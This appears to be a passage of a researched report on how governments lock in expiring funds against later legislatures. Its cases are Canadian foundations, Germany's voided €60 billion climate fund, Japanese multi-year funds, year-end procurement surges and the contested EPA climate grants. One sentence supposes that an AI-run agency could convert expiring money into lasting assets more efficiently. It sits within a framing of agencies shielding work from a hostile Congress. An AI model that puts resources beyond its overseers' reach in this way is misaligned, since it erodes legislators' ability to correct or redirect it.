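The government recorded each payment as an expense in the year it made the transfer. Suppose it has a $10 billion surplus and gives $1 billion to a foundation that will pay out $100 million a year for ten years. If the whole transfer counts as spending in the first year, the reported surplus falls to $9 billion. If only the foundation's grants count, the first-year surplus is $9.9 billion, and the other $900 million counts as spending over the next nine years. Ignoring interest, the total is the same, but the first method records all of it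 in a year when the government has money to spare.

In *Placing the Public's Money Beyond Parliament's Reach* (2002), the Auditor General of Canada had already objected that this method lowered the reported surplus. The foundations still held almost all of the $7.1 billion paid to them by March 2001, so she did not yet count most of it as spending. But accounting standards did not rule out the government's method, and she continued to give its financial statements a clean opinion.

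The method also gave the government a reason to give up control. Under the accounting standard due to take effect in 2005–06, a payment to a body the government controlled would not have counted as an expense, because the money would still have been inside the government. The Auditor General suspected that the wish to record transfers as immediate spending had influenced the foundations' governance. In its 2005 reply to a parliamentary committee, the Government of Canada confirmed that the accounting and the governance were connected, and said that a power to redirect a foundation's money would be a strong, though not conclusive, sign of government control.

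Some transfers also seemed rushed. Some departments responsible for foundations told the auditors that they first learned how much the foundations would receive when the budget was announced. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Chapter 4, Accountability of Foundations*, some committee members suspected the government of rushing transfers to meet budget targets. The government replied that it made such decisions throughout the year, once it knew it could afford them.

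### What ministers and auditors gave up

Under the early agreements, ministers had few ways to change what a foundation did. They appointed only a minority of its directors, and those directors had a legal duty to act in the foundation's interest. The government could not change a funding agreement without the foundation's consent. In 2002 the Auditor General of Canada found that agreements with only two of the new foundations let a minister recover money, and only if the foundation broke the terms. Some agreements required a foundation that closed to give its remaining money to past grant recipients or similar bodies rather than return it to the government.

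Parliament lost its yearly review of the spending, and its auditor could examine how a department had arranged a transfer but not what the foundation did with the money. Parliament also often had little say in creating the foundations. The Standing Senate Committee on National Finance (2005) counted 23 foundations that had received $10.5 billion by fiscal 2004–05. Parliament had created only four of them by statute. The cabinet had set up the other 19 under general company law, and they received about $3.8 billion under funding agreements that ministers did not have to present to Parliament. The government paid one clean-technology foundation $50 million before Parliament had explicitly approved the foundation's programme or funding.

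By 2005 most agreements let ministers recover unspent money when a foundation closed, and all those in the audit had procedures for dealing with breaches. Eight of the agreements also let ministers check whether the foundation was following its terms, although no minister was carrying out or planning such a check. None of these powers helped a new government that had different priorities. Ministers usually changed the terms by offering a foundation more money, so a new government that used this method had to spend more to redirect money the foundation already held.

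The government argued that research and health projects need funding they can rely on for years. The head of the Canada Foundation for Innovation told senators that universities could plan laboratories and recruit researchers because they knew money would be available three to five years later. The head of Canada Health Infoway said that guaranteed funding made provinces more willing to commit their own money. The government also insisted that although it had paid the foundations before they needed the cash, the programmes already needed the funding to be secure.

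The need for stability is a good reason for a long commitment, but a weaker one for paying all the cash at the start. Canada's comptroller general told the Senate committee that he was exploring whether the government could record the expense without making the payment, to protect taxpayers' money. If the money stayed with the government, however, a later Parliament could take it back more easily, and partners such as the provinces would have less reason to rely on it. The need for stability also doesn't explain why Parliament's auditor should have no access to the foundations.

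The government then hired the accounting firm KPMG to evaluate 16 foundations. KPMG concluded in 2007 that they were generally achieving their intended results and were an appropriate tool where a programme needed independence and several years of funding. Running costs were about 3 to 4 percent of spending at the largest foundations, compared with 5 to 6 percent at the government's own research councils and infrastructure programme. At most of the smallest foundations, they were between 29 and 51 percent. The evidence on results came largely from the foundations' own reports and evaluations and interviews, and most projects were too recent to judge. KPMG was more doubtful about seven permanent endowments, which could spend only their investment income. It found no clear sign that they needed more time for their work than foundations with an end date, and the government had less chance to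 renegotiate their terms.

### How Canada regained control

A 2005 law allowed Parliament's auditor to conduct performance audits of any foundation that had received at least $100 million within five consecutive fiscal years. The next year the government accepted that it controlled four of the foundations for accounting purposes, including the Canada Foundation for Innovation and the Millennium Scholarship Foundation. It added their finances to its own statements for fiscal 2005–06, which cut the recorded federal debt by an estimated $5.2 billion, according to the Government of Canada's *Government Response to the First Report*. The Public Accounts Committee reported that the change satisfied the Auditor General. But the change returned no cash to the government, and Canada Health Infoway and Genome Canada remained outside its accounts.

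The Auditor General had told senators she was unsure whether Parliament could change a foundation's terms after the government had paid out the money. Parliament later changed the terms of the Millennium Scholarship Foundation. Under the Parliament of Canada's original 1998 text, any money left when the foundation closed would have gone to public colleges and universities for scholarships. A 2008 law, reproduced with the Government of Canada's *Budget Implementation Act, 1998* (1998), instead ordered the foundation to pay its debts, return unused private donations, deposit the rest in the treasury, and hand its records and databases to a government department.

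Parliament could therefore override the original closing rule and take the money and the data. But the government had let the foundation finish its ten-year mandate, as Tamburri (2009) reported, so the law could recover only what was left after a decade of scholarships. Parliament had also created the foundation by statute, which it could amend. Taking money from a privately incorporated body by law would have been a larger step, since the government had promised that money by contract.

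Sustainable Development Technology Canada lasted longer. The Auditor General of Canada (2024) found that the foundation had awarded $59 million to ten projects that did not meet its requirements, and that its board had not followed conflict-of-interest rules in 90 cases connected to funding decisions. These failures occurred even though the government appointed seven of the 15 directors, including the chair. On 4 June 2024, the government announced that the National Research Council, a federal agency, would take over the foundation's work. Lowey (2026) reported that 167 funding agreements had moved to the council by March 2025 and that the foundation no longer existed.

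The government had promised the foundation $2.1 billion over its lifetime, according to The Logic. The much smaller programme that replaced the foundation has told at least one company that it has no money left until March 2027. Moving the agreements gave the government control of future grants but did not recover the money the foundation had already paid out.

Canada kept using upfront funding after the audits. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Up-Front Multi-Year Funding* lists $15 million for an agricultural policy institute under an agreement that ran from 2006 to 2022. Departments, however, may pay in advance only in exceptional circumstances under a payments directive from the Government of Canada (2024), and they may not carry money into a later year by prepaying or by moving it to a revolving fund. The cabinet could therefore approve money for a foundation to use in later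 years, but a department could not set aside its own leftover money in this way.

### Germany's unused permission to borrow

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, contains a "debt brake" that limits the federal government's annual borrowing, adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35 percent of economic output. Parliament may suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency, as it did during the pandemic.

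The German government ended 2021 without needing €60 billion of the borrowing that parliament had approved for that year. In early 2022 a new coalition passed a supplementary budget for 2021 that moved this unused authority to a fund for climate and energy projects, soon renamed the Climate and Transformation Fund. The government also changed its accounting so that the borrowing counted against the debt brake in 2021, when the limit was suspended, even if the fund did not borrow until years later. Like Canada, Germany recorded the cost in a year when it was easier to bear, but it moved permission to borrow, whereas Canada moved cash.

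Opposition members of parliament from the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. On 15 November 2023 the court declared the law void on three grounds, each of which it considered sufficient.

First, emergency borrowing has to respond to the emergency. The government argued that climate investment would help the economy recover from the pandemic. The court left parliament some room to judge which measures would help, but required a fuller explanation the longer the crisis had lasted and the more remote a measure was from the crisis's direct effects. It found the explanation for the €60 billion inadequate.

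Second, the debt brake applies to each year separately. Parliament has to declare an emergency for a particular year, and the resulting permission to borrow more is valid only for that year. If the government could save the permission in a fund, one emergency would allow extra borrowing long after it had ended. The court held that these yearly limits also apply to special funds that have no legal existence apart from the federal government.

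The court's third ground was that parliament has to pass a budget in advance, which rules out a supplementary budget adopted after the year it amends has ended. Otherwise, parliament could always rewrite the old year's budget in January to use whatever the government had not spent by December.

The fund lost the €60 billion at once. Because the government had not yet borrowed most of it, the court did not have to ask grant recipients to return money. The finance ministry froze new commitments across much of the budget but continued to honour existing ones. The government then closed a separate energy-relief fund that relied on similar borrowing, and parliament declared an emergency for 2023 to cover what that fund had already spent. The government also cut the climate fund's plans and ended its electric-car purchase subsidy early. Arguments over the remaining budget gap helped break up the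 coalition in November 2024.

In March 2025 parliament amended the Basic Law to let a new fund borrow up to €500 billion outside the debt brake for infrastructure and climate projects, with €100 billion of it going to the Climate and Transformation Fund. The amendment also exempted most defence spending above 1 percent of economic output from the debt brake. The climate fund could therefore receive more than it had lost, but only after two thirds of both chambers had openly agreed to the borrowing, whereas the supplementary budget had needed only an ordinary majority.

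### Japan's multi-year funds

Japan's constitution requires the cabinet to present a budget for each fiscal year, and ministries generally need permission to carry money into the next. They can avoid this limit by using a fund, or *kikin*. The Diet, Japan's parliament, approves a subsidy, often in a supplementary budget late in the year. The ministry then pays the money to a public agency, foundation or business association, which spends it over several years. In the supplementary budget of late 2020, for example, the government set aside ¥2 trillion for a Green Innovation Fund at NEDO, a public agency for energy and industrial research, to support projects for up to ten years.

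These balances grew during the pandemic, from about ¥2.4 trillion at the end of fiscal 2019 to ¥16.6 trillion at the end of fiscal 2022, according to government figures. Much of the increase was for long projects the government wanted to support, so a large balance does not by itself mean that a fund's money was idle. But some funds had stopped giving grants and were paying only their own administrative costs.

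Unlike the early Canadian agreements, Japan's subsidy rules let the government recover money from a fund. If a minister finds that the fund holds more than its work requires, the body holding it must return the excess. The national Board of Audit can also inspect bodies that receive state subsidies. But the ministry that asked for the money decides whether a balance is excessive, and it may prefer to keep the money available.

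The cabinet then reviewed all the funds. In December 2023 it decided that new payments should normally cover only about three years of a fund's needs, and that funds should have measurable goals and end dates. The review led to plans in April 2024 to return roughly ¥550 billion to the treasury, about 3 percent of the funds' balance at the end of fiscal 2022. The share may have been small because most of the money had a real use, or because ministries estimated generously what their funds still needed.

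### Visible funds and hidden balances

The three countries differed in who held the money and in how much of it the government could regain:

| | Canada | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moved | Cash | Permission to borrow | Cash |
| Who held it | Independent foundations | A fund inside the federal government | Public agencies and outside bodies |
| Who challenged it | The Auditor General and parliamentary committees | Opposition members, in court | The cabinet's own review |
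| What followed | Wider audits and new accounting; later, Parliament took one foundation's remaining money | The court cancelled all €60 billion | Ministries planned to return about ¥550 billion |

The German money was the easiest to recover because almost none of it had left the government, and because the opposition could ask a court to enforce a constitutional limit. Canada's Auditor General objected for years but could not cancel a transfer. Her reports did lead to wider audit powers and helped bring four foundations into the government's accounts. In Japan, the rules allowed recovery from the start, but whether money was returned depended on ministers and the bodies holding it.

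No agency in these cases escaped its government's control. Canadian departments sometimes did not know how much their foundations would receive until budget day. Japanese ministries came closer, because they could ask for a fund and then helped decide how much of it to return, but the cabinet and the Diet still had to approve the money.

The US offices that parked expiring money at GovWorks had no such approval, so once auditors found the hidden balances, officials could demand unused money back under existing law. The Canadian and German governments made their transfers openly and claimed the legal power to do so, which meant that undoing them took a new statute or a constitutional ruling.

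## What procurement statistics show about expiring money

Auditors and courts examined particular purchases and funds, often after someone had complained. Procurement records cover millions of ordinary contracts, so they can show how widespread late spending is. They are weaker evidence of whether expiring money builds lasting capability or is only spent in a hurry.

### The size of the surge

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined US federal contracts from fiscal years 2004 to 2009. Agencies committed 4.9 times as much money in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average earlier week. That week accounted for about 8.7 percent of the year's contract spending, compared with 1.9 percent if agencies had spread it evenly. Liebman and Mahoney argue that agencies hold money back in case of unexpected costs and, if those costs never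 come, spend the reserve before it expires.

The year-end surge has continued. US civilian agencies committed $13.1 billion to contracts in the last four days of fiscal 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contractors Prepare to Weather Uncertain New Fiscal Year Start* (2025). That was about 4.5 percent of their total for the year, or four times what they would have committed in four days at an even pace. In fiscal 2025 they committed 37 percent of the year's contract money in the last quarter, based on figures in Bloomberg Government's *Nondefense Contract Spending Fell in Fiscal 2025* (2025).

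The Defense Department's sums are larger. In *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners*, Open the Books, which campaigns against government waste, counted $93.4 billion of defence contracts and grants in September 2025, including $50.1 billion in the last five working days. Since 2008 the department has averaged $62.4 billion in September and $28.9 billion in other months.

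Congress causes part of this rush. *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (Fichtner and Albanese, 2018) cites GAO's finding that stopgap funding laws, mid-year cuts and government shutdowns lead agencies to delay spending until they know how much they will get. The government ran on stopgap laws for all of fiscal 2025, so some of that September's purchases may simply have been delayed from earlier in the year.

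### Furniture, software and building work

In Liebman and Mahoney's data, the surge was especially large for construction, furniture and office equipment, and information technology. Most of these purchases last beyond the year. Since 2008, the Defense Department has spent an average of $257.6 million on furniture in September, compared with $38.8 million in other months. Yet the $225.6 million it spent on furniture in September 2025 was only about 0.2 percent of its total spending that month. It also spent $6.9 million that month on lobster tail, which would not last into a later budget year.

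Technology made up a larger share, at $5.9 billion, with $3.5 billion going to services such as technical support and cable television and $2.4 billion to goods such as laptops and software licences. Open the Books could not compare the figure for goods with other months because of a fault in the government's search tool, so the figure does not show that these purchases surged.

European data show a different mix. *Examining year-end spending spikes in the European Economic Area* (McCue, Prier and Lofaro, 2021) compared quarterly spending from 2009 to 2018 on contracts large enough that European rules require governments to advertise them. It found last-quarter surges more often in services and supplies than in building works. Large building projects may take too long to tender for officials to start them late in the year. The advertising threshold is also much higher for building works than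 for supplies, so the data leave out the smaller repairs and refits that would be easiest to order in a hurry.

Estonia's government pushes investment, military spending and general administration towards December, but not social security, education or health care, according to *Do governments go Christmas shopping*, an article from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The article attributes this to uncertainty about revenue, which leads ministries to postpone what they can until they know how much money has come in. Equipment and building work are easier to postpone than pensions, so spending on lasting assets can be concentrated at year-end even if nobody chose those assets for their durability.

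Governments also give expiring money to outside bodies. Eichenauer (2020), in *December Fever in Public Finance*, studied the daily contributions of 27 rich countries to the World Bank from 2002 to 2013 and concluded that the end of a donor's fiscal year caused spikes in its contributions. Because donors' fiscal years end on different dates, she could separate this effect from that of the World Bank's own calendar. In an earlier version of the paper, Eichenauer (2016) found spikes in contributions to all types of funds. These contributions are closer to conversion than a September furniture order is, because the money has left the donor's budget and the recipient can hold it, as the Canadian foundations did. But the dates do not show whether donors wanted to put the money beyond a later government's reach or only to use up their aid budgets.

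### Ratings of late technology projects

Liebman and Mahoney judged quality using the IT Dashboard, a public website where agencies report the cost, schedule and risk of their technology projects. Among the 686 projects with usable ratings, those started in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on the statistical model. If one in ten projects from earlier in the year got a poor rating, these odds would imply that about two in ten last-week projects did at the low end of the range, and nearly four in ten at the high end.

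The Justice Department had special authority to move unused money into an account for later technology spending. Congress had permitted this form of conversion, as it had with the health department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund. Justice spent only 3.4 percent of its technology money in the last week of the fiscal year, while other agencies spent 12.3 percent. Open the Books cites the same research but gives the second figure as 23 percent. The quality of Justice's year-end projects did not fall, and was above average. This suggests that year-end projects go wrong because officials have to use the money at once, rather than because it is September. But Justice is only one department, and it may have managed its projects better for other reasons.

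*Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year* (Klymak and Baumann, 2022) discusses earlier work by Baumann, who found that UK departments also rush their spending at year-end, even though they can save unspent funds for the next year. He suggested that they procrastinate, because they report on spending and performance once a year and can put off the effort until the deadline approaches. If he is right, letting agencies keep unspent funds would not entirely end the rush.

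Fichtner and Albanese looked for the drop in quality in later data and did not find it. They studied 208 technology projects from fiscal 2014 to 2017, including 57 that agencies had signed in September. On a scale from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), the September projects averaged 4.11 and the others 3.90. Delays and cost overruns were almost unrelated to the signing month.

The test is weaker than the original study for several reasons. It compares the whole of September with the rest of the year, so ordinary purchases from early in the month could hide poor ones from the last week. It also uses simple correlations, which do not allow for differences between agencies or project sizes. The cost data contain obvious errors, such as a project that appears to have cost about 2,800 times its planned amount, and a few entries like that can obscure a real pattern. The ratings used in both studies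 are also doubtful, because a GAO review of 25 technology programmes found that officials had understated the risk of 19. The case for lower quality therefore rests mainly on the original study, which was more careful but covered one set of projects from more than a decade ago.

### Prices in Ukraine

Klymak and Baumann studied prices instead of subjective ratings. Since 2016, all Ukrainian authorities have had to use an online procurement system, ProZorro, which records every bid. A department first publishes the price it expects to pay. If that price is above 50,000 hryvnia (about $1,760), it must hold an auction in which suppliers can cut their prices over three rounds. Below that, it can choose a supplier directly. The study covers 10.79 million purchases from 2017 to 2021. Ukraine's fiscal year ends in December.

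| Month | Purchases (thousands) | Average value (hryvnia) | Bidders per purchase | Share above the auction threshold | Price as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 123 | 187,000 | 2.2 | 19.1% | 93.6% |
| June | 183 | 101,000 | 1.8 | 16.7% | 95.3% |
| November | 258 | 93,000 | 1.7 | 15.6% | 95.6% |
| December | 348 | 84,000 | 1.4 | 8.4% | 97.6% |

Departments spent 34 percent more in December than in an average month but made 79 percent more purchases, so the surge consisted largely of small orders. Many of these orders may have been for lasting goods such as printers, but few can have been for anything as large as a data centre.

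Part of the price difference comes from having fewer bidders. After adjusting for other differences between purchases, Klymak and Baumann found that December prices were at least 1 percent higher relative to the department's estimate. Prices rose most for goods with varied features, which make offers harder to compare. They also used a neural network to infer suppliers' costs from their bids, and estimated that suppliers' margins on the less competitive purchases were about 7.5 percent higher at year-end.

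These losses are modest and would hardly discourage an agency from buying, because an agency that will lose its money in three days still gains by paying a few percent too much. In the US, competition also does not always seem to weaken at year-end. Among nearly 32,000 contracts at the Departments of Energy and State, Fichtner and Albanese found almost no relation between signing in September and either open bidding or the number of bidders.

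### What contract records leave out

A contract record usually gives the date, supplier, amount and type of purchase, but not the reason for it. An agency might order servers in September because Congress passed its budget late, because an emergency reserve turned out to be unnecessary, or because officials feared that the next Congress would refuse to fund them. All three orders look the same in the data, so researchers cannot use the size of a September surge to distinguish the two motives in the economic models.

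An agency that wanted to protect its work from a hostile Congress could also buy equipment in March, when it would have more time to choose, and the purchase would not add to the year-end surge. Money parked with another agency would not add to it either, because a purchase appears in the contract data only when the other agency signs a contract, which at GovWorks could be more than a year later.

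The totals are also incomplete. The Pentagon publishes its contract data 90 days late, and the published totals leave out classified contracts. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government counted $277.2 billion of civilian contracts for fiscal 2025. Three months later, its *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) put the figure at $287 billion, so early counts can be billions of dollars too low.

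A purchase's category is a poor guide to how long it lasts. "Information technology" can cover a one-month support contract or a payments system that an agency uses for twenty years. None of these studies tracked how long agencies used what they bought. The IT Dashboard ratings come closest, but a project that runs late can still produce a system that lasts for decades, and a well-rated one may stop when its funding does. Contract databases do not contain the kind of evidence that could settle the question, such as the inspector general's count of unopened masks and gloves at the Capitol.

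### Whether better preparation would help

If late purchases are often poor, rushing may limit how much expiring money an agency can turn into assets worth keeping. A badly built system may also need repairs that make the agency more dependent on Congress for money.

Better preparation could remove some of that protection. Suppose the agency with $12 million left in September has already paid for its best projects, and the best one remaining would be worth $8 million if done well. If rushing halves that value, the agency gets only $4 million. If it had written the specifications in June and compared suppliers in July, it might have gotten the full $8 million. The project would still be worth less than it cost, because preparation improves how the agency carries out a project without giving it better projects to choose from. An AI-run agency could perhaps keep such plans ready all year, and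 so lose less value to haste than present agencies do.

Suppliers may limit what even a well-prepared buyer can purchase. In a survey cited by Klymak and Baumann, some UK public managers had negotiated long-term contracts that let them order at a fixed price at any time, but found that suppliers were too busy near the end of the year to meet the demand. Preparation would help more with goods that suppliers have in stock, or with purchases the agency could move to a quieter month.

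Eichenauer found smaller year-end spikes in countries with higher administrative quality. Her data concern payments to the World Bank, so they do not show whether such countries buy better equipment. But if capable agencies tend to spread their spending over the year, they could also spread their purchases of lasting assets. An agency good at turning expiring funds into such assets might then have a smaller September surge than a disorganised one, and an auditor who looked only for surges would miss it and examine the disorganised agency instead.

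## Attempts to take back money and assets already committed

Most late purchases are too small for anyone to try to reverse. Large commitments are more likely to be challenged, especially after an election, when a new administration may want to stop its predecessor's programmes and a new Congress may want the money back. The largest current dispute in the United States concerns $20 billion that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) awarded weeks before its authority to do so expired.

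### Twenty billion dollars at Citibank

In 2022, section 60103 of the Inflation Reduction Act gave EPA $27 billion for a new Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund. As Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* explains, EPA had to use the money for grants to states, municipalities, tribal governments and non-profits to finance low-carbon technology and other ways of cutting emissions. EPA had until 30 September 2024 to obligate the money.

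EPA put $7 billion into Solar for All, a programme for household solar power. In August 2024 it awarded the other $20 billion to eight non-profits, which planned to finance clean-energy and efficiency projects. The two largest awards were $6.97 billion for Climate United Fund and $5 billion for the Coalition for Green Capital, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026).

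Recipients of federal grants usually draw money from the Treasury as they need it. These eight instead had accounts at Citibank, which acted as the government's financial agent, and the money was there long before they could lend most of it. Canada had paid its foundations in much the same way. Obligating the $20 billion had already put it beyond an ordinary rescission, and depositing it also let the recipients argue that the money was now theirs.

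The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and soon froze the awards. Climate United sued on 8 March. Three days later EPA sent the recipients a notice of termination, citing concerns about fraud, waste and the award process, and "misalignment with the Agency's priorities". Lee Zeldin, the EPA administrator, called the fund a clear case of waste and abuse. But when Judge Tanya Chutkan asked for evidence of fraud, EPA produced none and turned to broader concerns about oversight (Phillis, 2026, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*).

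On 15 April 2025 Chutkan issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still being argued. It barred EPA from carrying out the termination, restricted its power to suspend or end the awards in other ways, and required Citibank to pay costs the recipients had properly incurred before the freeze. A day later the D.C. Circuit appeals court paused the payment requirement and ordered both sides to take no action with the money, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.*

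### A repeal worth $19 million or $17 billion

Section 60002 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, repealed section 60103 and rescinded "the unobligated balances" of the money provided under it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that this would save only $19 million, because EPA had already committed the grants and had little left except money for administration and oversight. EPA claimed that the same words covered $17 billion, according to E&E News' *Why the megalaw didn’t kill Biden’s biggest climate program*.

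The gap depends on whether the March termination was valid. Suppose one recipient still had $900 million in its account when the law passed. If EPA had lawfully ended the award, it could argue that the money was no longer obligated and that Congress had rescinded it. If the termination was unlawful, the money was still obligated and the rescission did not cover it. The recipients told the court that all their funds "were and are obligated".

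Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chaired the committee responsible for the section, said before the vote that it rescinded all unobligated funds (Capito, 2025, *H.R. 1*). After the law passed, the committee's senior Democrat, Whitehouse (2025), complained on the Senate floor that court filings had put a "spin" on it. In an earlier statement reported by E&E News, he said nobody in the negotiations had disputed the $19 million estimate. He added that Republicans had wanted the repeal because they worried that EPA might win in court and "suddenly" have nearly $20 billion back.

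Whitehouse opposed the law, so his account should be treated with some caution. If his account is right, the legislators who wrote the repeal were deciding what EPA could do with the money after winning, rather than trying to ensure that it won.

EPA also used the law to end all Solar for All grants on 7 August 2025, arguing that it no longer had administrative money to oversee them, according to the Environmental Protection Network. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats replied in a letter that the repeal was not retroactive. If EPA's argument is sound, Congress can undo $7 billion of signed grants by withdrawing a few million dollars for the staff who supervise them, so refusing to fund running costs would work against grants as well as equipment.

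### How ten judges divided

The recipients lost the first round on appeal on 2 September 2025, when a D.C. Circuit panel set aside the injunction by two votes to one. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that most of the claims were "essentially contractual" and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. In her view, EPA had met any duty to spend the money when it made the grants, and ending them later was part of managing public funds. Judge Nina Pillard dissented, arguing that the majority had mistaken an attempt to dismantle a programme for an ordinary dispute over contract terms.

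The full court agreed in December to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision. At the hearing on 24 February 2026, the government's lawyer, Yaakov Roth, said that EPA could no longer restore the programme because Congress had repealed the law behind it. Before the repeal, EPA had said it would award the money again, according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA and climate groups battle in court over canceled $20 billion*. A win for EPA would therefore now end the programme, whereas in early 2025 it might only have changed who ran it. The judges asked both sides for further briefs on the repeal.

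The D.C. Circuit issued its one-page ruling in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026) on 4 August. Six of the ten judges voted to keep the ban on carrying out the March 2025 termination. The court split five to five on the rest of the injunction, which also stays in place because an even split leaves the lower court's order standing. News reports gave the vote as 6–4, but that count applies only to the ban.

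| Judges | Keep the ban on carrying out the termination? | View of the 2025 repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Pillard, Wilkins, Childs, Pan, Garcia | Yes | It probably does not affect money already obligated and paid into the accounts |
| Millett | Yes | It removed the money for administration, so a court probably cannot make EPA spend other funds on running the grants |
| Srinivasan | No, though he would have kept it without the repeal | EPA could probably now end the grants without breaking the 2022 law |
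| Katsas, Rao, Walker | No | EPA could probably now end the grants without breaking the 2022 law |

The six judges reasoned that EPA had tried to end the grants "based solely on a policy disagreement" with a law that required it to spend the money. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan would have joined them if not for the repeal. By the official estimate, the repealing law rescinded almost none of the grant money, but it lost the recipients his vote and left half the court believing that only the grant agreements now limit what EPA can do. Judge Patricia Millett accepted a version of the argument EPA had used against Solar for All.

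EPA could try again with a new termination notice, and the court did not decide whether that would be lawful.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

On the day of the ruling, the D.C. Circuit ordered its hold on payments to end seven days later. But two days after the ruling, EPA announced a deal in which the recipients agreed to leave the money frozen while the agency appealed. According to *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026), the deal spared the recipients an emergency request to the Supreme Court that might have gone against them. If the justices take the case, the money could stay frozen until summer 2027.

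The government filed its petition, *Zeldin v. Climate United Fund*, No. 26-589, on 2 November 2026. As of 3 December the court had neither accepted nor refused it, according to *EPA climate grants* (Johansson 2026). About $16 billion is at stake, the share of the five non-profits that sued.

The government first disputes which court should hear the case. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims for money go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to keep a programme going. If the grants are only contracts, a new administration can stop them at once and argue about compensation later. Compensation isn't guaranteed. The day after the first appeal hearing in May 2025, Roth (2025) wrote to the judges about how EPA might defend itself against a claim for breach. The recipients answer that they are enforcing a law that required EPA to spend the money,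 and that a contract court cannot remedy the loss of a whole programme.

The Supreme Court has tended to side with the government on this point. It did so over cancelled teacher-training grants and, in August 2025, over many grants from the National Institutes of Health. Soon afterwards, Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, discussed whether the climate grants raised the same issue. On 16 November 2026 the justices declined to review an order protecting another group of grants, according to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). But that order rested on freedom of speech, so it does little to help the climate lenders.

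The petition's other question is whether a repealed law can still support the injunction. The government argues that EPA "cannot violate a statute that no longer exists". The recipients argue that the repeal did not make EPA's earlier acts lawful, and that Congress worded section 60002 to leave existing grants unaffected. The recipients seem to have the stronger argument about the March 2025 termination, because the 2022 law was in force when EPA acted. But an order about future conduct needs a duty that still exists, so the government's argument seems stronger for any new termination.

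Meanwhile the freeze has had much of the effect that recovering the money would have had. Climate United cut its staff from about 80 to fewer than ten, according to SDG News, a small news site. The site also reported that Power Forward Communities, which had planned a team of 30 for its $2 billion award, was down to two, and that the Justice Climate Fund had asked to close a $940 million award after spending $13 million. Money that a recipient had already moved was safer. In October 2026 the appeals court confirmed that the hold did not cover funds the Coalition for Green Capital had withdrawn before the hold took effect.

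Bob Wagman, who heads the association of lawyers practising before the Court of Federal Claims, told Phillis he would hate to see only programmes with "a four-year life" get support. That is the best argument for letting grants survive an election, but it applies to the president and not necessarily to Congress, which has never voted to take the grant money itself. A law that expressly ordered recipients to return the money would raise different legal questions, probably including whether the government owed them compensation.

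### An outside body with a disputed birth

The Biden administration chose Natcast, a non-profit, to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research programme under the CHIPS Act of 2022. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department signed a long-term funding agreement with Natcast. That August, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the department would take back up to $7.4 billion and run the programme through its own standards institute. Natcast soon laid off most of its staff.

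Lutnick argued that the previous administration had created Natcast unlawfully, so he did not need to show that Natcast had misused the money. The Government Corporation Control Act forbids an agency from setting up a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorises it. The CHIPS Act required the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre and have a public-private consortium operate it, which can be read as permission for something like Natcast. But the act did not name Natcast or expressly authorise the department to found a corporation.

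If Lutnick was right, the agreement's terms gave Natcast little protection, since a body with no lawful basis can hardly enforce its contract. This argument was weaker against the climate lenders, because Congress had provided for grants to non-profits and EPA had run a competition. An official who wants an outside body to outlast an administration would therefore do better to have Congress create it by name. But Congress could then amend that law, as Canada's Parliament did with its scholarship foundation.

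### Tax collectors hired with ten years of money

The Inflation Reduction Act also gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, almost $80 billion on top of its annual budget, available until September 2031. The agency used part of the money to hire staff, and its workforce grew from about 79,000 in 2022 to more than 100,000 by the start of 2025.

The long deadline should have protected these jobs from the yearly budget, but an agency cannot obligate salaries years ahead and instead records them roughly as employees earn them. Most of the money for future staff therefore stayed unobligated, and Congress could rescind it. Three laws between June 2023 and March 2025 cancelled about $42 billion, more than half of the original sum. If the agency had signed long contracts for computer systems instead, much less of the money would have been easy to rescind.

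The new administration then cut the IRS workforce before the money ran out. It offered employees several months' pay to resign, and dismissed or tried to dismiss many who were still on probation. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who reports to Congress on the agency's service, counted 102,113 employees before the cuts and 75,702 in mid-2025, a fall of 26 percent. In about six months, the IRS had lost more people than it had gained since 2022.

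These examiners left before the budget authority that had paid for them ended. A later Congress can restore the money in one vote, but the agency would still need years to recruit and train replacements.

### A tunnel in Texas

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, in a 54-mile ring-shaped tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas. By the autumn of 1993, the Energy Department had spent about $2 billion, contractors had dug more than 14 miles of tunnel, and the estimated cost had risen from less than $6 billion to about $11 billion.

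The House of Representatives had voted to end the project in June 1992, but the Senate saved it. In October 1993 the House rejected it again, by about two to one, and this time the Senate gave way. Congress then provided $640 million, which the department used to close the project down.

The $2 billion already spent was gone whether or not Congress continued, although supporters warned that stopping would waste it. Finishing would have cost roughly another $9 billion, so stopping saved more than $8 billion even after paying to close. In the five-year laboratory contract, by contrast, most of the supplier's cost came at the start, so a later Congress saved little by leaving early.

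Congress recovered almost none of the $2 billion spent on the Superconducting Super Collider, because few buyers want part of a tunnel. Texas, which had contributed several hundred million dollars of its own, took over the site, and a chemical company bought it in 2012. Some of the physicists left the field. The project had strong political support, with contracts in many states and a tunnel already partly dug, but it still could not survive one year without new money.

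### Running out the clock on Congress

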